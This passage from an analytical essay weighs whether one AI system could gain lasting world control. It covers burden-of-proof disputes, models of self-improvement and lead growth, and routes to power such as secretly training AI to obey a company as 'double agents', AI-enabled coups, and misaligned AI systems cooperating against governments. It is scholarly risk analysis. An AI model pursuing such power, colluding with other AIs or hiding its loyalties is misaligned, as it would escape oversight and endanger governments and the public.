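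The most disputed prior comes from economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and Karnofsky thinks transformative AI could raise that to 100 per cent or more. That would be a sharp break from the two-century record, but he replies that growth sped up over most of history. One projection of this longer trend has growth passing 30 per cent a year sometime between 2043 and 2065.

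A commenter objected that the recent slowdown is unlike anything before it. In the past, growth had normally sped up by the time the economy had doubled three times. The economy has doubled three times since 1965, but annual growth has fallen from about 6 per cent to about 3. Progress in computer hardware has slowed as well. Karnofsky answered that he had claimed only that the trends make an explosion in growth plausible enough for people to take separate evidence about AI seriously, not that they point to one. He added that without the slowdown he would have written the series very differently. The commenter still saw fairly strong evidence against an explosion, and suspected that they really disagreed about hardware.

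By the end, the two were arguing about how strong the evidence was, which is more useful than arguing about who had to produce it. In Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky gives most of these priors a modest purpose, "rebutting the idea that there's a giant burden of proof". But he also says that specific arguments for transformative AI arriving after 2100 are close to nonexistent. Their scarcity is weak evidence unless people have looked hard for them, and Thorstad has since offered some arguments against rapid growth.

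Karnofsky objects more generally to putting the burden on whoever expects something abnormal. Presumably some people will live in the most important century, and he distrusts any rule that would reliably lead even those people to deny that they do. This is a good reason to keep a prior above zero, but it doesn't show that the prior should be high.

### The Gothenburg dispute

Dare and Kingsbury hold that when people are trying to find the truth, both sides should normally give reasons. An uneven burden of proof suits activities with other aims. In a formal debate, for instance, a mistake counts against a team only if its opponents point it out, because the judges are comparing the debaters, not looking for the right answer.

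Three academics in Gothenburg disagreed about whether superintelligence deserves this even treatment. The computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the linguist Shalom Lappin criticised Bostrom and Häggström at a seminar in May 2016, then published their case in *AI Dangers* (2017). They say that much if not all of the argument for existential risk from superintelligence rests on "mere logical possibility". They find it hard to calculate a meaningful probability for this risk, but think it is "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and say that most leading AI researchers agree.

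Their first reason is that computer chips had improved exponentially, while AI had advanced in irregular spurts. They add that AI's recent successes were in narrow tasks such as recognising images, that nearly all relied on large amounts of data that people had labelled, and that none of the programs improved themselves. Copying the brain also looked unpromising to them, since scientists had mapped essentially all the connections in a nematode worm's brain by 2006 and still understood little about how it worked. By contrast, they think the science of climate change and gene editing is good enough to estimate the danger.

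These were fair reasons in 2017 to doubt that superintelligence was close. Several are no longer persuasive, because language models learn mostly from unlabelled text and can do a wide range of tasks, and AI now does a growing share of AI research. The conclusion went too far even at the time. Dubhashi and Lappin say AI was too immature for a credible risk assessment, but that would also rule out confidence that the risk was tiny. Their appeal to expert opinion is doubtful too. Thorstad cites a 2016 survey in which the median researcher gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within 40 years. Superintelligence would be a further step, but anyone who gave human-level AI those odds would need another reason to call superintelligence exceedingly unlikely.

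Häggström replied in a 2017 blog post. He thought all three of them agreed that superintelligence is possible in principle, since intelligence comes from physical processes and evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible mind. The open question was whether people could build one this century. He set out two hypotheses:

- **H1:** superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not be able to reach it by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
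- **H2:** superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology will be able to reach it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

Häggström says that Dubhashi and Lappin treated H1 like "all swans are white", assuming it was correct until somebody refuted it by building a superintelligent machine. He says they dismissed evidence for H2 as showing only a logical possibility. When he raised Ray Kurzweil's proposal to scan a brain and run a copy on faster hardware, they mentioned one possible complication and dropped the whole idea.

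Häggström's term "vulgopopperianism" refers to using the swan example to put the whole burden of proof on whichever hypothesis one dislikes. To show what is wrong with it, he imagines an opponent who dislikes H1 instead. The opponent says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a definite obstacle, such as a mathematical proof that no method can find a superintelligent design except by blindly searching an astronomically large number of possibilities. Until someone produces such an obstacle, the opponent takes H2 to be correct and dismisses the case for H1 as a "mere logical possibility". Häggström thinks this argument is exactly as arbitrary as Dubhashi and Lappin's.

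He treats the hypotheses alike because neither is obviously more plausible at the outset. They differ logically in that a single machine could refute H1, but this affects only what would settle the matter conclusively. It doesn't make H1 more probable, and evidence short of proof can count for or against either hypothesis.

Treating them alike means holding both to the same standard. Someone who does so might still give one of them a probability of 10 or 90 per cent rather than 50. The date also matters, because treating them alike at the outset would have been much harder to defend if Häggström had chosen 2020 instead of 2100.

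A reader commented that superintelligence could not develop from anything in current methods, and later said that he and Häggström both had locked-in positions. Häggström pointed out that only the reader had a strong opinion about which hypothesis was true. This is a fair point under the rule that whoever makes a claim must prove it, because Häggström was claiming very little. Dubhashi compared the worry about AI to the fear that a particle collider might create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström answered that physicists had strong arguments for the collider's safety, but that nobody had comparable arguments for AI.

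### From superintelligence to a singleton

Häggström's symmetry applies only partly to a singleton. An AI singleton will exist by 2100 only if all five links in the chain, from general AI to lasting control, hold by then.

If each of the five links starts at 50 per cent, the singleton starts at only about 3 per cent. For the singleton to start at 50 per cent, each link would need about 87 per cent. Both sides should still meet the same standard of evidence, but they have no reason to begin with equal probabilities. Häggström's imagined opponent would also be in a weaker position here, since he would have to presume that all five links hold just because nobody had found an obstacle to any of them.

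Karnofsky's estimates show how quickly the probability of such a chain falls. He gives transformative AI a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it does, he sees at least a 50 per cent chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in the world. If that happens, he sees at least a 50 per cent chance that whatever replaced them would be able to create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. At those minimums, the combined probability is one-third after the second step and one-sixth after the third. Even this outcome need not be an AI singleton, because many AI systems or digital copies of people could be in charge.

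Walton's simpler rule is that a plan deserves only as much confidence as its weakest part. In terms of probability, this sets an upper limit. If four links each have a probability of 90 per cent and a fifth has 30, the singleton can be at most 30 per cent likely, and the product of all five is about 20 per cent. Sceptics can therefore focus on the link they doubt most and grant the rest for the sake of argument.

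But the number of links in the chain is partly a choice. Someone could split each of the five links in two, give all ten a 50 per cent chance, and bring the combined probability below 0.1 per cent without any new evidence. Sceptics' explanations also have several parts. To keep up by copying the leader, rivals must learn of each advance, have the hardware to use it and act in time. And a single link may hold in several ways, since a system might gain control through persuasion, wealth or force.

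The length of the chain supports the claim that an AI singleton is unlikely, but gives much less support to the claim that one is impossible, because a chain with a 3 per cent chance of holding may still hold.

### Whoever's error would cost more must prove

Walton describes a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should treat it as loaded until he has checked. Dare and Kingsbury give the example of a householder who offers his ladder to a handyman and says it is safe. They think the householder should have to show that it is, because one fall would be worse than a hundred uncleaned gutters, and not because he made the claim.

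Rules like this guide action. Larry's decision to be careful with the gun doesn't change the chance that it is loaded. Tuzet (2015), writing about legal argument, separates reasoning about what is true from reasoning about what people should treat as true. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, similarly argue that courts must make practical decisions, while the aim of a discussion is often just to change how confident people are of something. A discussion may not need a threshold at which one side has proved its case.

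For a singleton, the rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build a system that might take over. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a similar argument about AI in general. It argues that even a 1 per cent chance that people will, within a decade, develop technology that humanity might not survive is a credible near-term risk, which justifies precautions and urgent research. On this view, the builders' critics don't have to show that a disaster is likely.

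But an error in either direction may be harmful. Larry can check a gun in seconds, but halting AI could mean giving up medical treatments. Measures to prevent an AI singleton might also concentrate power in one government and so help to create another kind of singleton. In the ulcer case, Dare and Kingsbury report a defence of the cautious doctors, who already had a safe treatment that healed about 95 per cent of patients and knew that the antibiotics had side effects. Concern for safety there favoured the established view. So before anyone can apply this rule, they have to compare the harm from both errors, and that takes evidence too.

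### Arguing from ignorance

To argue from ignorance is to conclude that a claim is true because nobody has proved it false, or false because nobody has proved it true. Textbooks usually call this a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are merely weak, and that other arguments of the same form are good.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare two examples. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a bad argument. "This drug is safe, because nobody has found any side effects" can be a good one if researchers have tested the drug properly. Its strength follows from Bayes' theorem:

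P(safe | no side effects found) = *l*(1 − *h*) / [*l*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *n*)*h*]

Here *h* is the prior probability that the drug is toxic, *n* is the chance that the test detects a toxic drug, and *l* is the chance that a safe drug passes. Suppose *h* is 50 per cent and *l* is 95 per cent. If the test catches 90 per cent of toxic drugs, a clean result raises the probability that the drug is safe from 50 to about 90 per cent. If the test catches only 10 per cent, that probability rises only to about 51 per cent.

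An omission can also be informative when the record is complete. If a timetable lists every stop and leaves out Hatfield, the train doesn't stop there. If a colleague hasn't said he will miss the office picnic, how much that tells us depends on how many people have replied. In an experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 72 students rated how convincing they found arguments of this kind, and their ratings varied with the subject. They gave an average of about 6 out of 10 to the argument that a book is on the shelf because the library catalogue doesn't say otherwise, which has the same form as the argument about ghosts.

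Tuzet distinguishes not knowing whether there are footsteps in the snow from having looked and found none. The singleton dispute is closer to not knowing, because researchers have looked, but not in a way that would reliably have found the answer.

The argument from ignorance is weak in both directions when the search was unlikely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50 per cent prior probability that some obstacle prevents a singleton, and that researchers had a 20 per cent chance of finding it by now if it existed. Their failure to find it lowers its probability only to about 44 per cent, so a believer can't conclude that there is no obstacle. With the same figures, a sceptic can't conclude that one AI has no way to take over just because nobody has found one, since the probability that a way exists also falls only to about 44 per cent. The 20 per cent is a guess, and a longer or better search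 would make either argument stronger. The sceptic's search has a particular weakness, because a way to take over might be something that only a superintelligence could find.

### What each claim owes

Dubhashi and Lappin were right that a bare possibility is no reason for alarm. It is easy to defend the claim that no law of physics forbids an AI singleton, but that claim does not show that one is likely. Nor does the fact that nobody has shown a singleton to be likely show that it is impossible.

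A single obstacle can block every route to a singleton by ruling out something that every route needs. A proof that no machine could ever far surpass people would do this. Several obstacles can also block every route together, even if each one blocks only some of them.

| Claim | What its supporters owe | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| An AI singleton is impossible | An obstacle, or a set of obstacles, that covers every route | Blocking one route, or pointing out that nobody has built one |
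| An AI singleton by 2100 is very unlikely | Evidence that at least one link will probably fail, or that several are doubtful | Calling it a "mere logical possibility" |
| An AI singleton by 2100 is likely | A mechanism that carries one system through all five links, and evidence that each will hold | Pointing out that nobody has found an obstacle |
| An AI singleton is possible | Little: a description that breaks no known law of physics | Nothing more is needed, but the claim gives no support to any of the others |
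| Nobody knows yet | An honest look at the evidence on both sides | Treating the lack of an answer as a reason to favour one side |

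## How one AI system could gain decisive power

Anyone who claims that an AI singleton is likely needs to explain how one system could gain lasting control. In the usual account, an AI that does AI research improves itself, pulls ahead of its rivals, uses its lead to gain power over the world, and then keeps anyone else from catching up. Each stage builds on the previous one, and each can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

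| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | An AI that can do AI research, and computers to run it on | Faster and faster progress | Improvements become harder to find more quickly than the AI becomes better at finding them |
| Lead | Fast progress and a head start | One system far more capable than the next | Rivals copy each advance, or progress stays slow |
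| Control | A large lead in capability | Power over armies, economies or governments | Others step in first, or capability doesn't translate into physical power |
| Lasting control | Control at one moment | A position nobody can overturn | Rivals recover, or whoever is in charge splits into factions |

### Self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good described the first stage in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good thought there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, though many people have since doubted it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats it as a problem about returns on investment, asking how much extra ability to work an AI gets from the work it puts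 into improving itself.

Bostrom expresses the same problem as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort applied to improving the system, whether by human developers or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. While people do the research, optimization power grows only about as fast as budgets and staff. Once the AI does most of the research, every improvement to the AI also adds to the effort behind the next one.

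Suppose the effort is proportional to the system's capability, *I*. How capability grows then depends on recalcitrance.

| As capability rises, recalcitrance ... | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion to *I* | d*I*/d*t* = *c* | Capability rises by the same amount every month |
| stays the same | d*I*/d*t* = *cI* | Exponential growth: every doubling takes equally long |
| falls in proportion to 1/*I* | d*I*/d*t* = *cI*² | Hyperbolic growth: every doubling takes half as long as the one before |

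The hyperbolic case has the solution *I*(*t*) = *I*₀ / (1 − *t*/*T*), where *I*₀ is the starting capability and *T* is the time at which the formula gives infinity. If *T* is 18 months, capability doubles after 9 months, reaches ten times its starting level after 16.2 months and a thousand times after about 17.98 months. Exponential growth with a nine-month doubling time would reach only four times the starting level after 18 months. Someone who watched the first year of the hyperbolic case would see capability triple and might conclude that nothing dramatic was happening.

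These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Real growth can't become infinite and would eventually meet limits such as the supply of chips or electricity, or the time experiments take. We can't tell from the formula where those limits are. If they allow only a fivefold improvement, growth would stop before the explosive part of the curve.

The speed of a return matters as well as its size. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. On average, each neutron in the reactor led to 1.0006 new ones, and the output doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a ratio of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that improves by rewriting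 its software might reinvest its gains within days, while one that needs better chips has to wait for somebody to build the factories.

Yudkowsky sketches three scenarios for different returns. If the return is well below one, self-improvement stalls, and a million AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one does. If it is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. If it is far above one and arrives quickly, the first AI to reach that point improves its own code, buys or steals more hardware, and soon has technology that nobody else has. Only this last scenario leads naturally to a single dominant system.

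His main evidence for high returns is human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to evolve. He admits that this is greatly oversimplified. The evidence also comes from natural selection working on brains, and the difficulty of improving a large computer program could follow a quite different curve.

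*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers more direct evidence by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability has been growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running them rises about 2.5-fold and their efficiency about tenfold. If AI research effort comes to match that of all human researchers and this growth continues, the total would be about 13 times as large a year later. The paper predicts that such growth would produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

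It also estimates how long the trends can last. Training runs could use perhaps 10,000 times more computing power before they hit limits such as electricity supply, and better algorithms might add another factor of 1,000. Together, these gains would average about fivefold a year over a decade, compared with more than tenfold a year in the years before 2025.

AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so the top half of Bostrom's ratio, the effort going into improving AI, is rising. Much less is known about the bottom half, which is how hard AI is to improve. Research effort can grow 25-fold without discoveries growing as much, and the usual objection to an intelligence explosion is that good ideas become harder to find. The growth figures also cover the whole industry, so they aren't evidence that one company will pull ahead.

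### How a small gap becomes a large one

Imagine a rival that follows exactly the same path as the leader but a fixed time behind. If both grow exponentially, the leader's advantage is

advantage = 2^(lag / doubling time)

For a rival three months behind, this gives:

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

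When Cotra (2026) wrote *Could a company overpower nations?* in June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for about two years, and customers could more or less swap one company's chatbot for another's. But she argues that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months will mean a much larger difference in capability. She sees a good chance that a company with such a lead would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

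Under exponential growth, the ratio between leader and rival stays constant. But according to Amadori and colleagues, those who expect the first actor with advanced AI to overpower everyone else believe that any gap can only widen once AI does the research. The absolute gap does widen under exponential growth, but the ratio widens only if the growth rate rises or the rival falls further behind in time. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate does rise. In the 18-month example, a leader three months ahead starts with an advantage of 1.17 times, which grows to 1.33 times after 9 months, 2.7 times after 16.2 months, and nearly 170 times after 17.98 months.

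Such a lead could be very short. When the leader reaches the limits of what its hardware and methods allow, a rival three months behind will reach the same limits three months later, and the advantage will be gone. The leader therefore has to use its advantage during those months or find a way to hold the rival back.

The fixed lag is a simplification too. Rivals can shorten it by copying published methods, hiring the leader's staff or stealing its models. The leader can lengthen it by keeping its discoveries secret, or by using its better AI to earn more money and buy more chips. The ratio is also hard to interpret without a unit for "capability". An eightfold advantage might mean eight times as many artificial researchers of the same quality, which would help a great deal in designing software but perhaps very little in persuading a parliament.

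### Whether close competition refutes the story

In August 2025 David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". In his post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces in full, he said those narratives predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others "in the dust". He saw instead that the leading models scored about the same on standard tests. Companies kept overtaking one another with each new release, which he thought should be impossible if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff. He also saw the models becoming specialised, with some better at coding and others at mathematics. He concluded that power over AI was more widely spread than many people had predicted, but allowed that "this could change".

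Sacks is right that companies would not keep overtaking one another if one had already achieved a takeoff, so none had by August 2025. This doesn't rule out a later takeoff, because the people he criticises expect runaway growth to begin only when AI can do most of the research. Until then, they should expect the overtaking to continue. With capability doubling once a year, a three-month lead makes a system only 1.19 times as capable, and the choice of tests could easily hide a gap that small. Specialisation is even weaker evidence, since companies may be making different products for different customers.

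The clustering still makes a single winner harder to explain, because the closer the rivals are when a takeoff starts, the faster growth has to be for one of them to pull far ahead. To gain a thousandfold advantage, a company with a one-year lead needs its capability to double about every five weeks. With a three-month lead, it needs a doubling about every nine days, and with a one-month lead, every three days. Someone who expected the first company with general AI to be years ahead should therefore be less confident in a single winner than before, though how much less depends on how probable close competition was on each view.

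Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* took the main lesson of the post to be that one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched. But it added that Google took over a search industry that already seemed settled. The example suggests that an early lead in AI may not last, since the early leaders in search lost their position, but also that competition can still end with one company dominating.

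Sacks also expected a large role for open models, which anyone can download and run. He thought they offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability of the best models at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost. No company can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied, so a leader would face many independent users with capable AI, not just two or three competitors. But the best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones. For them, as for the leader's competitors, a lag that matters little if progress takes years would be crippling if it takes weeks.

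Comparisons of public models also leave out whatever companies keep private. Amadori and colleagues mention an undisclosed OpenAI model that came second in a 2025 world programming final, and the leading companies still have stronger models than the ones they sell. A company could therefore be well ahead in private while its products look ordinary, and one that releases its best model early can look further ahead than it is. Close competition among public models is reasonable evidence about the market, but it is weaker evidence about who would lead a takeoff.

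### From a lead to control

An AI system could be the best in the world at research without controlling anything. Cotra's account of how such a lead might become power starts with defence. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, for example by repairing software before attackers find its flaws, detecting fraud, or defending against drones. As long as several AI systems are about equally good, a customer who distrusts one can check it with another. If one company's AI is vastly better than the rest, nothing else can defend against it, and people may have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude".

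From there Cotra sees two ways for the company to overpower a government. It could sell its AI to the army and the police while secretly training the AI to obey the company or its CEO, so that double agents would in effect run the government. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use a huge workforce of superintelligent systems to develop weapons that threaten even the US military. She calls the weapons route plausible, depending on how fast the takeoff is.

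One remedy would be to keep several companies equally advanced, but Cotra thinks this is hard to arrange and would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. She prefers two rules. Companies would have to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Someone independent would need to check that they did. A reader replied that governments were more likely to take over the AI companies, partly or completely, which would also concentrate power.

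*AGI and World Government* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a similar path from the first project to build general AI to a de facto world government. The project decides whom its AI obeys. If the AI quickly becomes superintelligent, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. Whoever ran the project could still hand power back, for example by publishing the models, but that would be their choice. Forethought claims only that, on present evidence, we "cannot rule out" a burst of progress that is very fast, lasts a long time and stays within one project.

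Forethought considers a private company the least likely to get this far. The company's government starts with far more physical force, and can monitor the company and seize it. A government project has no higher authority over it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they receive access to the AI. Countries left out of the project might also steal the models or attack the data centres. All of this depends on timing, because threats work only if the other countries understand what is happening while they are still strong enough to carry them out.

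### People using AI and AI acting for itself

Most of these scenarios have people at the top. Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, set the two kinds of takeover side by side:

| AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|
| People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| The AI has the wrong goals and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the small group |

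An AI takeover and a coup by people using AI may involve nearly identical technical steps. In either, an AI might break into computer networks, run a robot army and outmanoeuvre a government. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to control the whole world might do best to begin with a coup in the country that leads in AI. But only an AI takeover could produce an AI singleton.

The distinction affects which safeguards help, because making AI reliably obedient would prevent most AI takeovers but make coups easier. *Extreme power concentration* argues that obedient AI is so useful to a would-be dictator because it could replace the soldiers who might refuse to shoot and the officials who might work slowly. An AI acting for itself would benefit in the same way, provided its many copies cooperate with one another. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, Rose Hadshar of Forethought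 adds that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and that a vast AI workforce might bypass them.

It is easy to mistake a coup for an AI singleton, as a recent set of estimates shows. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published under a pseudonym (nonplus, November 2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Most of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader total about 8 per cent, because the company would first have to overcome its own government.

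The estimates combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and nonplus gives the estimates wide ranges. They are useful mainly for comparing one route with another. They are also conditional on the two assumptions, so someone who gave those assumptions a joint probability of 50 per cent would get only about 12 per cent from these routes. And they are almost no help in judging how likely an AI singleton is, because assuming that AI does what its controllers want removes the main way an AI could take power for itself. An AI singleton could still form under that assumption if the people in control deliberately handed power to the AI.

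Governments might also find it harder to stop an AI than a company. A government that sees a company becoming too powerful can send in the police. That works less well against an AI that already runs the police's computers, as in Cotra's scenario, and has goals that nobody knows about. Cotra also considers what could happen if the US and Chinese armies both depended on AI systems with bad goals. Those systems might cooperate against both governments even if they had different goals, though they would form a singleton only if they came to act as one.

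### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had the most powerful weapon in the world to itself. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American atomic monopoly from the first US test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The monopoly lasted a little over four years, many times longer than the gap between today's leading AI companies, but the United States did not conquer the world or stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

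According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Americans seriously discussed using their nuclear monopoly by building up the arsenal, then threatening an attack and carrying it out if necessary. The magazine argues that the United States could in theory have made itself a singleton. Why it didn't is disputed, and the explanations have different implications for AI.

Perhaps America's early nuclear lead over the Soviet Union was never decisive. The early bombs were few and about as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki, and aircraft had to carry them deep into a huge country with a very large army. On this view, a lead in one technology, even a terrifying one, can fall well short of control. A bomb can destroy a city but can't be used to govern it or to search every laboratory for a rival weapon. The comparison with AI is weakest here, because a sufficiently capable AI could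 not only fight but also govern, search and guard.

Or perhaps the advantage was decisive and nobody was willing to use it. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks the United States probably could have prevented the Soviet bomb but "didn't push it". Another guesses that killing millions of people would have been politically unacceptable when nobody could call it self-defence, and adds that what counts as a decisive advantage therefore depends on one's values. If this is right, the monopoly is evidence about the restraint of a democracy just after a world war, and offers little comfort about an AI with no such scruples, or about a dictator. It also raises the question of whether any supposed route to control would require the system to do something that it, or the people it depends on, would refuse to do.

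Timing matters under either explanation. Asterisk notes that guesses about how soon other countries would get the atomic bomb were crucial to American policy. A leader that expects its monopoly to last has little reason to act at once and may miss its chance. If it expects to lose the monopoly within weeks, it has more reason to strike early, and so do its rivals.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) points out that the nuclear monopoly gave the United States unparalleled influence, but the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. This one case refutes the idea that large leads always turn into domination, though it can't establish how often they do.

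### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The country that leads in AI might not need to attack anyone to gain a decisive advantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether economic growth alone could be enough. It sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this, and describes its conclusions as tentative.

Countries' economies have recently grown roughly exponentially. If two of them grow at the same exponential rate, an economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. General AI and capable robots could change this, because a country could use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought models it with the same hyperbolic equation as the worked case of self-improvement, with output in place of capability:

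*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is the same for every country. A larger economy reaches the steep part of its curve sooner. If one economy starts twice as large as another, it will be 11 times as large when it is 90 per cent of the way to the point where its formula breaks down. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much.

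The first difficulty is that other countries can trade with one another. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could together outgrow it. In this model, a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought considers it plausible that the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

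No country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, the United States would have to rediscover a great deal before it could make those chips itself. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Because every country would shrink by the same proportion, one with more than half of world output would keep its share and could then outgrow the others. It might also avoid most of the damage by cutting its trade ties slowly.

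The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that technology spreads, because others can copy what the leader had to discover. This is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. After general AI, American companies would compete to sell artificial brainpower to the rest of the world, where most of the factories and workers are. If an AI in California told workers in Germany how to build a better robot, Germany would then have both the robot and the knowledge of how to make it. Stopping this spread would take a large and well-coordinated effort that would make the leader poorer in the short run. Forethought thinks a US-led group of countries might try it against authoritarian states, or a small group might try it after a coup.

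A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects secrets to leak much less once AI does the research, because no human employees will know them and no human spy can join a company of AIs. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or maybe months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This may be right about leaks from inside laboratories, but customers could still learn some secrets by taking apart the robots they buy.

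Gaining this much power would be harder for a single company. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company today earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. Forethought gives an example in which a company has a monopoly on the best AI and nine months before a competitor catches up. It starts with $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and has to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. If its capital doubles every month, it has $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling takes a year, which was Forethought's own estimate for the period just after general AI, it has less than $2 trillion. Forethought later added that faster doubling is more plausible if the company's AI has already gone through a period of rapid self-improvement. The company's government would also have to choose not to intervene.

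Peaceful growth has an important advantage over conquest as a route to a singleton, because it gives other countries no obvious moment to resist. But the singleton would be an AI only if the AI owned the winning economy or controlled the people who did. A company that let its AI make every major decision might gradually give it that control, while its shareholders noticed only that profits were rising.

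### Keeping control

Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires the ability to prevent threats, so controlling the world for a year would not satisfy it. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets a similar condition, covering only cases where a small group's power becomes structurally entrenched.

The most direct way to keep control is to stop anyone else from building a comparable AI. Amadori and colleagues describe how a leader with a decisive advantage could shut down every other AI programme by threat or force. Others hope that a group of democracies could stay ahead and then negotiate a ban with the countries behind them. Either way, the leader needs to monitor the world's chip factories and data centres indefinitely, because a single hidden project might end its supremacy.

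The leader could also gain a permanent advantage by claiming most of the resources in space. If technology eventually reaches a limit, countries that have fallen behind will catch up technologically, however large the gap once was. Forethought argues that control of space resources could still keep the leader ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of the world's output that claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources would keep that share even after everyone had the same technology. It is much less clear whether a country with 60 per cent of the world's output could claim nearly everything, since the others would have good reason to stop it.

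Threats from inside may be harder to remove. Suppose that 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. By the same logic, 26 of the winners could then outgrow the remaining 25, and 14 of those 26 could outgrow the other 12. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, that AI might allow its members to make promises they can't break, and that a single country's government could prevent a split by force. Amadori and colleagues say it isn't clear that a state which won an AI race would remain stable.

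If an AI in control really were a single agent, it would not die, as human rulers do, or need to share power with generals or heirs. But it would probably run as a very large number of copies, and it would have to keep them working towards the same ends as they learned different things in different places. To keep improving, it would also have to build more capable successors and make sure they wanted what it wanted, which is the same problem its makers faced.

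## Arguments that no single AI could dominate

An AI singleton forms only if all five links hold, so a sceptic can attack any one of them. Six arguments are common, and even if they all worked, they would support different conclusions.

| Argument | Link it attacks | What it would show if it worked |
|---|---|---|
| No machine can have general intelligence | Someone builds general AI | An AI singleton is impossible |
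| Improvement will slow down | AI becomes far more capable than people | A sudden takeover is unlikely, or a slow one comes later |
| Capability is spread across the economy | One system gets far ahead | A lone winner is unlikely |
| Advanced AI will be many separate services | One system gets far ahead and acts for itself | A lone winner is unlikely |
| Rivals will block any leader | A lead becomes control | Control is unlikely, or comes later |
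| No ruler can hold everything | Control lasts | A perfect singleton is impossible, or an ordinary one breaks up |

### General AI cannot exist

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of axioms and rules strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove every truth of arithmetic. He constructed a sentence that amounts to "this sentence cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove it, which makes the sentence true.

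The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasoned in four steps:

1. A machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system, that is, a set of axioms and rules.
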